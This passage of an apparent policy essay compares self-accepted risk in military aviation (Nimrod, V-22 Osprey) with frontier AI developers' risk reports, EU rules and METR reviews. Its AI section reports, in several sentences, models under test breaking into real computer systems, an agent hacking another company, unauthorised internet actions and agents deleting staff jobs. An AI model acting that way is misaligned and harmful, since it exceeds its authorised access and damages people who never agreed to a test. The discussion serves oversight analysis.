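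Under the standard, an acceptable risk is one that the right official is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". The definition is circular, since a risk becomes acceptable when somebody accepts it. Programmes should eliminate a hazard if they can, and otherwise reduce it as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. Unlike ALARP, this rule lets an official reject a worthwhile fix because it exceeds the budget.

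Organisations can also change the standard's risk matrix. A U.S. Air Force supplement for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre in Tennessee, relabels "serious" risks as "medium". The centre's commander can accept even a high risk without consulting anyone outside the centre, and the centre notifies the safety offices above it within five working days. It must review each high risk every year.

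### One step in the estimate

Because the risk level determines who signs, a small change in an estimate can move the decision to a different person. In a made-up example, the failure of a hydraulic pump would destroy an aircraft, and engineers expect 1.2 such losses per million flight hours. The programme draws the line between "remote" and "improbable" at one per million, so the hazard is catastrophic and remote, which makes the risk level "serious". The program executive officer must accept the risk, and the users must agree.

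The engineers then revise the analysis without changing the pump. They now assume that in a quarter of cases the crew will notice a warning light and land in time, which lowers the estimate to 0.9 per million. The hazard is now classed as improbable and the risk as medium, so the program manager can accept it alone. If the fleet flies 100,000 hours a year and the assumption about the crew is right, the expected gap between crashes has grown from about eight years to eleven.

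The program manager also controls the budget that would pay for a new pump and the schedule that would slip while it was fitted. With an estimate of 1.2 rather than 0.9, the manager would have to ask a superior for a signature and persuade the users. Even an honest manager can lower the estimate by questioning the pessimistic assumptions harder than the optimistic ones. Boeing had a similar incentive when it classified MCAS.

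Any system with thresholds has this problem. Imprecise thresholds like the NRC's would be harder to use here, because officials need to know which decisions are theirs to make. A more practical safeguard would be to have engineers outside the programme check any new estimate that lowers the rank of the person who accepts the risk.

### Nimrod

Britain's armed forces had safety cases, as offshore operators did, but no outside regulator had to accept the military ones. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in the lower fuselage, where the crew could not reach the fire and there was no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

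Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In a 2017 talk to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he traced the causes of the fire back more than 30 years. The original design and later modifications let fuel reach pipes at 400 degrees. Leaks in the 1970s and 1980s became so familiar that people stopped worrying about them. The RAF then flew the ageing aircraft harder and kept postponing its retirement, while the Ministry of Defence reorganised itself and cut spending.

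The Nimrod's safety case, prepared in 2004–05, was the best chance to find the danger. The ministry contracted the work out to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, took part, and very few knew it existed. The safety case did not address the missing fire suppression, although fuel and hot pipes lay close together. Officials signed it off as complete during a PowerPoint session, when 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft, still lacked proper mitigation.

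The RAF's mechanics at Kinloss knew about the fuel leaks, but the RAF did not use their knowledge. Instead, the manufacturers wrote the safety case, and they would have had to criticise their own design to do it thoroughly. Officials made this worse by approving the whole document in one sitting, so nobody had to sign a specific statement that fuel could reach a hot pipe in a bay with no extinguisher.

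Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases were routinely outsourced. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced bulky documents, partly to justify their invoices. They described an old aircraft's original design and ignored its age. They also tended to give the customer the answer it wanted, that the aircraft was safe. Auditors checked that people had followed the process but seldom assessed whether the argument was sound.

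Some of the problems with the Nimrod safety case had little to do with who accepted the risk. Lord Cullen heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, even though the railways had an outside regulator. A senior railway inspector told him that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". An outside regulator does not guarantee a useful safety case, but one that read the Nimrod's critically might have asked what the unfinished 40 per cent contained.

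Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The armed forces would write them in-house, keep them short and give front-line crews and mechanics a major part in the work. He also wanted the regulator to own a single risk case for each type of aircraft.

In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to write the rules for military flying and audit compliance. It also began appointing duty holders, officers who are personally answerable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and ALARP. Duty holders serve at three levels, from the commander of a base or force up to the head of the service. An officer who cannot get the risk low enough must stop the flying or refer the problem upwards.

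The arrangement resembles the one between HSE and an offshore operator, except that the Authority is part of the Ministry of Defence. It is separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft, but the same minister is ultimately responsible for all of them. It is therefore much less independent of them than HSE is of an oil company, although far more independent than anyone who reviewed the Nimrod's safety case was.

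### The Osprey's gears

The V-22 Osprey tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. The US Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy have about 400. Four fatal accidents from 2022 onwards killed 20 service members, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). GAO released that report on 12 December 2025, the same day Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the aircraft, released its own review.

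The worst of the four accidents began with a flaw in the steel of a gear. The Osprey's gears contain an alloy called X-53, which occasionally has impurities, called inclusions, that leave weak points inspectors cannot detect. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reported that NAVAIR and the manufacturers had known about inclusions since 2011. The first in-flight gear failure that investigators attributed to an inclusion happened in 2013. Engineers at Bell, the company responsible for the gears, formally assessed the risk in 2014, 2020 and 2022. There were ten such gear failures before November 2023, and all ten aircraft landed safely.

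Bell's engineers had also assumed, optimistically, that the aircraft could keep flying if one of five gears that share a load broke. In November 2023 one cracked on an Air Force Osprey off Japan, and its fragments stripped the teeth from the neighbouring gear. The aircraft crashed, killing all eight people on board. Ground tests later showed that such a crack could cause a catastrophic failure in as little as five minutes, according to The Air Current.

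The crew had flown for 49 minutes after the first warning of metal chips in the gearbox oil. At the time, the Air Force advised crews to land as soon as practical after three such warnings. The accident investigation found that the V-22 Joint Program Office, which runs the programme for all three services, had not passed on findings about the gearbox from earlier risk assessments. GAO's Diana Moldafsky told Congress that this limited the services' opportunities to change their guidance and training (Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*). Requiring users to agree to a serious risk gives them little protection if nobody tells them about it.

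It is unclear whether anyone had accepted this risk before March 2024. According to an AP story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), NAVAIR's review dated the gear problem to 2006 but found that the programme office did not formally assess or accept it until March 2024. That is consistent with Bell's earlier assessments if nobody in the office had signed them. In that case, the Osprey flew for years with a potentially fatal hazard that Bell had analysed but no official had accepted.

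The services handled the next failure better. In November 2024 a gear broke on another Air Force Osprey shortly before the aircraft landed in New Mexico. The services paused flying, and NAVAIR finished a new risk assessment the following month. NAVAIR estimated that inclusions caused catastrophic failures at a rate of up to 7.45 per million flight hours, about 75 times the limit of 0.1 per million that the military typically sets for a new design. Commanders from all three services signed acknowledgements, and the aircraft resumed flying under restrictions.

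Self-acceptance is at its most defensible here because the commanders knew the estimate, signed it and judged that the Osprey's speed and range were worth the danger. A sceptic could still object that the restrictions imposed after the crash off Japan were too weak, since the services told crews to stay within 30 minutes of a landing place but the gearbox could fail in five minutes.

### Eighty-five per cent or ninety

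The planned fix for the gears is to melt the steel three times instead of twice, which removes more impurities. This fix has produced a real case of the re-rating problem.

In December 2024 NAVAIR predicted in an assessment that the new steel would cut inclusion failures by 85 per cent. That would lower the rate from 7.45 per million to about 1.1, just above the threshold of one per million that separates "remote" from "improbable". NAVAIR concluded that the risk would stay serious "for the foreseeable future". *The HASC V-22 Osprey Hearing* (Laird 2026), a sympathetic account by a defence analyst, reports that NAVAIR's commander, Vice Admiral John Dougherty, told a House hearing in February 2026 that the same change would reduce the probability by "an order of magnitude" and turn a serious risk into a medium one. A tenfold cut would leave about 0.75 per million, below that threshold.

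NAVAIR may have had better data by then. But the reduction needed to cross the line is 87 per cent, which falls between the two predictions. Over 800,000 flight hours, roughly what the fleet had flown by the end of 2024, the first prediction implies 0.9 catastrophic failures and the second 0.6. The difference is small for the crews, but it determines whether a program manager can accept the risk without the users' agreement.

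The starting figure is uncertain too. NAVAIR called 7.45 an upper bound, because inclusions had caused one crash and two near misses in about 800,000 fleet hours, or 3.75 per million hours. An 85 per cent cut from 3.75 would make the risk medium. But by the usual statistical methods, three events are consistent with any true rate between about 0.8 and 11 per million. An 85 per cent cut would lower that range to between 0.1 and 1.6, so the data do not show whether the risk would be medium.

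### Risks with no signature

Reports that the services had "accepted" dozens of serious Osprey hazards for years are slightly wrong, and the truth is less flattering. The programme office had identified 79 risk assessments since 2010. Moldafsky's testimony gives their status in June 2025:

| Status | Number | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 45 | Measures are in place and the office has accepted the residual risk |
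| Monitored, general | 6 | Ordinary hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes, accepted for the life of the programme |
| Monitored, other | 9 | The office is watching for trends before it decides on a response |
| Open | 19 | The office knows of the risk but has not yet analysed it or responded with a measure |

The office had therefore accepted 51 of the risks and had not yet decided on 28. The median age of those 28 was about nine years, and 17 of them were between 6 and 14 years old. If a program manager serves three years, a typical undecided risk had already been under three managers.

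NAVAIR counted differently, listing as unresolved some risks that the programme calls "controlled" or "accepted". According to The Air Current, the review found 12 unresolved Osprey hazards rated catastrophic and remote, more than for any other Navy aircraft, and another 16 rated catastrophic and improbable. Newsday reported that the Osprey's catastrophic risks had gone unresolved for more than ten years on average, compared with six for the Navy's other aircraft.

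Nobody accepts the combined risk, either. Each signature covers one hazard, and an official who accepts the twelfth may not consider the other eleven. If each of the 12 remote hazards caused one catastrophe per million flight hours, the lowest rate in its category, together they would have caused about ten in the 840,000 hours the fleet has flown. They have caused three, so some of the estimates may be too pessimistic, or the controls may be working. But that rate is still about 36 times the usual limit for a new military design. NAVAIR checked that limit rigorously when it first certified the aircraft, but acknowledged in its review that it did not regularly check how much risk had accumulated since.

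The largest gap in the process is that it leaves out staffing risks. Of the 242 causes that investigators reported for serious Osprey accidents, 138 were human errors in operating the aircraft, including poor supervision and training, and 73 were failures of the aircraft itself. Units told GAO that shortages of skilled mechanics and experienced crews were among their top safety concerns. The programme office ruled these shortages out of scope because the services manage their own people, so the sign-offs required by the standard covered the gears and the clutch but not staffing.

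### Slow fixes

The new gearboxes started to arrive in January 2026, about six months later than planned. The Air Force and Navy expect to finish fitting them in 2029 and the Marine Corps in 2033, according to Defense One (2026). Slow production may account for much of this delay. Each Osprey has two of these gearboxes, so 417 aircraft need 834. At the current rate of 12 a month, making them would take nearly six years, even without spares. At the February hearing, Representative John Garamendi asked officials whether they needed money or legal authority to go faster. They said the upgrade was already fully funded. Congress could presumably still pay for a second production line.

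Production rates do not explain the delay in fixing the V-22's clutch. Pilots first experienced a "hard clutch engagement", in which the clutch slips and then suddenly grips again, in 2010. The programme classed the hazard as catastrophic but remote and tried a redesign, but its engineers did not fully understand the fault. In June 2022 a hard clutch engagement caused a crash in California that killed five Marines. In 2023 the programme limited how long the part could stay in service. *V-22 Program Update*, Dougherty and Walsh's 2026 written statement to Congress, reports that the fleet then flew more than 127,000 hours without another incident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* gives late 2027 as the date for the redesigned part.

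A limit on flight hours is cheap and needed no new invention. It took 13 years because the programme was looking for the cause and a permanent fix, and no deadline forced it to adopt a simpler measure in the meantime. An official who had to accept the hazard again every year might have asked for one sooner.

### The services' reply

The services did not dispute the findings. Dougherty and Brigadier General David Walsh, the program executive officer responsible for the Osprey, told Congress that they had closed 24 of the 32 recommendations in NAVAIR's review and were carrying out all of GAO's. A new forum of senior commanders now oversees the aircraft and reports to the services' vice chiefs. Dougherty also said a policy change would ensure that he, as the Navy's airworthiness authority, could see all the risks on the aircraft. It is worrying that this required a policy change. GAO still listed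 all five of its recommendations as open in July 2026, though it takes time to check each measure before closing a recommendation.

The two officers also said that changes to the aircraft, training and maintenance over 20 years had eliminated 29 safety risks and downgraded another five. The V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) describes the 29 as catastrophic and counts 176 safety-related hardware changes since 2006. That is a lot of work, and leaving it out makes the criticism of the 28 undecided risks look harsher. The five downgrades are harder to judge, since a rating can drop when a part improves or when the risk is estimated more generously.

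Others think GAO was unfair to the aircraft. Laird (2025) argues in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* that its long-run accident record is near the middle for American military aircraft, and that tight budgets and declining training have raised accident rates across many fleets. GAO's figures partly support this, since human error was the most common cause of accidents. GAO also found that the Air Force's Osprey had 88.7 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2023 and 2024, compared with 13.9 for the Marines' version. The airframes are similar, so missions, crews and the small size of the Air Force's fleet must explain some of the difference.

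But the serious accident rate rose in both services, by about 60 per cent in the Marine Corps and 75 per cent in the Air Force compared with the previous eight years. The Air Force's Osprey had the highest rate of 37 aircraft types in five of the nine years that GAO examined. These figures may exaggerate the danger to crews, because GAO counts any accident that costs at least $600,000 as serious, and damage to an expensive aircraft can cost that much without anyone being hurt. Laird's defence also doesn't answer the main criticism, because an aircraft with an average record can still have a fatal hazard that its managers have known about for a decade.

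### What a signature can do

Asking a particular person to accept a particular risk has advantages. Someone has to write down the hazard and estimate its risk, and someone senior has to review it if the risk is large. The Osprey's commanders could not have claimed to be unaware of the December 2024 estimate, as the FAA's head of aviation safety did with the 737 MAX, because they had signed to accept the risk.

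The services could still ground an aircraft when they had accepted its risk themselves. They grounded every Osprey for more than three months after the crash off Japan, without a regulator forcing them to, whereas the FAA kept the MAX flying after its first crash. But the crash off Japan was the Osprey's fourth fatal accident in less than two years, so the services did not react quickly.

The weakness of self-acceptance is that officials may not decide whether to accept a risk unless someone asks them to. The Nimrod's mechanics were never asked about its safety case, and for years no official had to accept or reject the risk from the Osprey's gears. Crew members told GAO that they trusted the aircraft but added, "We're worried about what we don't know." An outside body with the power to refuse approval could have demanded a decision. GAO can only recommend one, and Congress usually hears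 about a hazard after it has killed someone.

The officials who accept the risk also work for the same employer and need the aircraft. An Osprey commander who refuses a risk loses a capability that no other aircraft provides, and a program manager who refuses one has to find the money for a fix. They may still judge the risk correctly, but they are poorly placed to notice when they don't. NAVAIR's own review described the program's failings bluntly, which suggests that people inside a service can challenge its decisions effectively. NAVAIR ordered that review in September 2023, after three fatal accidents, and published it more than two years later.

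Some of these faults would be easy to correct. The Navy has already told its program executive officers to review every risk in their programs each year and to brief crews on the open ones. It could also make each acceptance expire, so that a new official would have to renew it or order a fix. Requiring a second signature for the aircraft's total risk would make someone add up the hazards that officials now consider one at a time.

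## Frontier AI developers accepting their own risk

Frontier AI developers mostly write their own standards for accepting risk, unlike the officers who accept the Osprey's risks under a standard that somebody else wrote. Each company chooses which dangers to test for and how much danger is too much, then judges whether its own model has reached that point. The US government has intervened in some releases in 2026, but European rules and American state laws still leave the decision to release a model largely to the developer.

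### Europe's written scheme

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, issued in July 2025, gives the clearest description of how a developer should accept risk. Its safety rules, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cover "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm of a kind that only the most capable models could cause. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to deal with this risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act places binding duties on the same companies, and following the Code is one way to meet them.

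A company that signs commits itself to these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that divides each major risk into tiers, based on what a model can do, and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1).
2. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.
3. It compares the results with its own tiers, leaving a safety margin for tests that miss something and safeguards that fail.
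4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again (Measure 4.2).
5. It writes a Model Report that justifies the decision and names the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2).
6. It gives the report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time of release. It may take up to 15 business days longer if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and already has an interim report (Measure 7.7).

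The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. Beyond that, the developer has a lot of freedom. In a made-up example, a company worries that its model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It sets a tier at which 30 per cent of novices, with the model's help, complete a harmless practice version of the laboratory work. It subtracts a margin of 5 percentage points, which gives a working limit of 25 per cent. In a trial, 24 of 100 novices succeed, and the company finds the risk acceptable. With a margin of 8 points, the limit would be 22 per cent, and the company would have to add safeguards and start again. Chance alone could move the result of such a small trial by about 8 points either way.

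The Code requires an "appropriate" margin, and the company must justify its choice in writing. But the company picks the tier, the margin and the test, and nobody has to agree with it before release. The AI Office receives the framework within five business days of the company confirming it, which may be only two weeks before a model goes on sale. The framework must also describe whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to proceed, though a company could apparently meet this requirement by writing that they have none.

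An AI developer can start selling once it has sent its report, but an offshore operator in Britain cannot start production until HSE accepts its safety case. Even a British nuclear licensee that merely notifies ONR of a change has to wait for a reply.

### After release

The AI Act gives the Commission stronger powers once a model is on the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, too new to judge by their results. A recall is much less effective once the public has downloaded a model, because the company can only switch off copies on its own servers.

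To use its powers well, the AI Office needs people who can tell a good justification from a bad one. After finishing the chapter, the drafting experts called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, within a total of 200 for the whole Act. They thought highly of the existing staff but said there were too few, and that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays well above normal government rates and recruits directly from the leading companies. Hopkins said something similar about offshore inspectors. The Office also gets technical help from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, but METR relies on the companies for access.

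American state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Neither state sets an acceptable level of risk or makes developers wait for permission. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less, as offshore operators had under Britain's 1992 regulations. METR's guide for AI company staff covers these two laws, the EU Code and an Illinois measure, SB 315.

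### A verdict of "low"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an unusually detailed example of self-acceptance. Its voluntary safety policy commits it to publishing regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. It deals with misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), AI speeding up AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, is the company's responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, could have asked for an outside review of the report. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, it had not done so (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*).

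Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic justifies "low" by arguing that its models probably cannot carry out complicated plans in secret, that the faults it knows about are fairly mild, and that serious hidden faults are unlikely. It also expects its monitoring to catch most of the harm that either kind of fault might cause. Mowshowitz had expected stronger arguments, came away less reassured than before, and leaned towards "medium". It is hard to say who is right, because neither term is strictly defined.

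Anthropic did give numbers for the risk from new biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to build something much worse than Covid-19 at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance of success at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that anyone would then release the weapon at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. About ten such groups would produce the range Anthropic cited, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

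The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Anthropic also noted that a 1 per cent annual chance of another disaster on the scale of Covid could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A disaster ten times as bad, with the 0.2 per cent annual chance at the top of the range, would have about twice the expected cost. Anthropic's models would be responsible for only part of this, and the true figure may be far lower. Still, "low" is a surprising description of a risk with such a large upper estimate, and the people who would bear the risk had no say in how it was described.

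The report also lists things that had gone wrong. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for about 11 months Anthropic ran its models without their bioweapon filters for outside contractors, across 133 million exchanges. Someone had labelled the traffic as internal. Anthropic later changed a February verdict from "very low" to "low". The two appear to be connected, and if they are, the company had accepted a risk in February partly because of a safeguard that was not running. In another case, an employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring started a group of agents in a sensitive computing cluster. The company noticed the agents because they deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

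A regulator might not have found these faults, since the NRC missed years of boric acid corrosion at Davis-Besse. Anthropic found and published them, although it could have kept many of them quiet. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic a lot of credit for this but finds the mistakes alarming.

The report describes what Anthropic calls Model 2, a model somewhat more capable than anything the company sells, which it intends to keep for internal use. Anthropic reviews such models before its staff start using them, but the review is much shorter and consists mainly of discussions among senior people. Under the EU Code, developers should assess risk throughout a model's life, but the full assessment and the Model Report are tied mainly to putting a model on the market. A company could accept the risk of using its most powerful model every day without putting it on the market.

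### A factor of two

The most disputed part of the August report concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster research leaves less time to find problems in each model, and the acceleration could compound if better models help build still better ones faster. Anthropic's policy therefore contains an early warning threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

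Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The company was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speedup of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

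METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the warning threshold, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible as a description of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out what a reader worried about the threshold would most have wanted to know.

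On the same day METR published a broader study of the company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Its estimates and Anthropic's compare as follows:

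| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic in public, August | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times |
| Anthropic in private, August | Just under 2 times |
| METR's overall judgement, October | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| METR, from benchmark scores alone | 1.9 times; between 1.1 and 2.9 under other assumptions |
| METR, benchmark scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

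METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is less than double. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, reads the threshold as requiring that overall progress double and that AI be a plausible cause. On that reading, Anthropic had already crossed it. NAVAIR had the same difficulty in rating the Osprey's gears.

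Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold matters because its policy lists work that it plans to finish by then. This work includes much stronger security against theft and a system for logging and checking all important AI development inside the company. In August, Anthropic had made some progress, but its monitoring still did not cover every employee. It therefore had to judge whether the deadline had arrived while the work was still unfinished.

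In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. American law punishes companies that mislead investors, which may help explain why the plainest statement appeared in the filing.

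### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered, but it could not show readers why it believed AI was the main cause of the acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

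Anthropic says the redacted details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say by how much. According to Brinsa, McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's argument has some force, since publishing ways to speed up AI research seems unlikely to make AI safer. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which reason lay behind a particular redaction.

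A regulator could solve most of this problem by reading the evidence in confidence, as nuclear and aviation regulators do with trade secrets. METR also read Anthropic's evidence in confidence, but only because Anthropic agreed. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its February risk report, Anthropic put the risk from automated research at "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion and noted that the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The review seems to have had an effect, as METR said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

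The terms of outside review have varied, however. Anthropic could have vetoed the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It asked for minor changes and redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. In METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, redactions generally did not affect METR's conclusions, but by November they did. The evidence may become more secret as models become more powerful, when outsiders will most need to see it.

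### Who can change the rule

The company that applies the criterion can also change it. Anthropic's earlier policies required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain capability thresholds, and the company was supposed to pause if those safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a third version of the policy, which no longer required it to pause unilaterally (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others continued.

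That argument may be correct, but it would have been just as correct in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. By 2026 the commitment was closer to requiring a sacrifice. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, according to the policy's version history. Any company is free to pause, so the clarification gives outsiders no assurance that Anthropic would.

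The same rewrite that removed Anthropic's rule about when to stop also introduced the risk reports, which allow more scrutiny of its reasons for continuing. Without them, the public would know much less about the bioweapon filters or Model 2. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review the reports. A change in April gave the Trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

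Anthropic has kept adjusting its rules since. It lists version 3.4 as taking effect on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers, making it the fifth version in less than five months. Since its previous risk report, the company had reworded its thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons. Mowshowitz thought the first change harmless and the second too narrow, because it considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts. Definitions do need to improve as people learn more, but the NRC has to publish a proposal and take comments before it changes its rules, and a reactor owner cannot edit Regulatory Guide 1.174 before its own assessment.

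### Why leave it to the developer

Developers' best argument is that nobody else can keep up with the pace of new models. If HSE's 180-day assessment had applied to the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, it would have ended in January 2027. By late September, Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The regulator would have been approving models that the company was about to retire, while users waited for a better and possibly safer one. This is a strong objection to a full review of every model, but a weaker one to having a regulator set the thresholds, or approve the safeguards that a company uses for successive models.

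Methods for measuring AI risk are also immature. Anthropic wrote in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its research threshold was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A regulator with the same data would face the same doubts. Penny and colleagues' warning about fixed rules in fast-changing fields applies to AI more than to most fields. But weak measurement also leaves room for bias, as it did on Wilkinson's gas platform.

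Developers also know their own systems best, though their advantage may be smaller than they think. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but the gap shows that insiders' impressions can be a poor guide. With good access, a small outside team took less than three months to reach a judgement that McCandlish largely shared.

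Without being ordered to by a regulator, companies sometimes decline to accept their own risks. Anthropic is keeping Model 2 to itself, although it has not given a safety reason that would explain the decision. In August, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after its own tests showed large advances in cybersecurity and in coding without supervision, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

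### Why not

A developer pays most of the cost of waiting and gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and another four weeks of safety work would halve that chance. The work is worth $500 million to the world. If each day of delay costs the company $10 million, waiting costs $280 million, so the company ought to wait. But if the company could pay at most $50 billion in damages, the work is worth only $25 million to it, and it will release the model now.

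Competition makes this worse. If a rival is about to release something just as dangerous, even a conscientious company may conclude that delaying would protect hardly anyone. In its report, Anthropic considers both the total risk from its models and the risk they add to what other companies already offer. This added risk falls as rivals' models get more dangerous. Several developers could each honestly conclude that they were adding little while their combined risk kept growing. As with the Osprey, nobody accepts the combined risk.

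The harm has also begun to reach people outside the companies. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, being tested without their usual cyber safeguards, gained access to real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In the same month, an OpenAI agent under test hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI said in August it would slow its development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

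All of this happened during testing, so a regulator that only approved releases would have had no release to refuse. Putting the government in charge of the tests does not guarantee better results either. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's own testing.

The owners of the systems that Claude entered had not agreed to take part in a test, and outsiders have had trouble finding out how often such incidents happen. In August a member of Congress asked Anthropic for the logs and for the number of times in the past year that a model inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Anthropic replied two weeks later, but in a second letter Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because it included no logs and did not give the number. A single member cannot compel the company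 to answer, but Congress could, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urged it to subpoena the unredacted METR assessment too.

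## United States government control of AI releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of its own. No US statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. By August the administration had finished a written scheme for reviewing such models, which it called voluntary and kept secret. The arrangement works somewhat like regulator approval but lacks most of the features that let outsiders judge an approval.

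### An order that disclaims licensing

The administration was mainly worried about hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at cybersecurity work, including attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, President Trump abandoned a draft order in May that asked for 90 days' early access to the most capable models. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, asks for up to 30 days.

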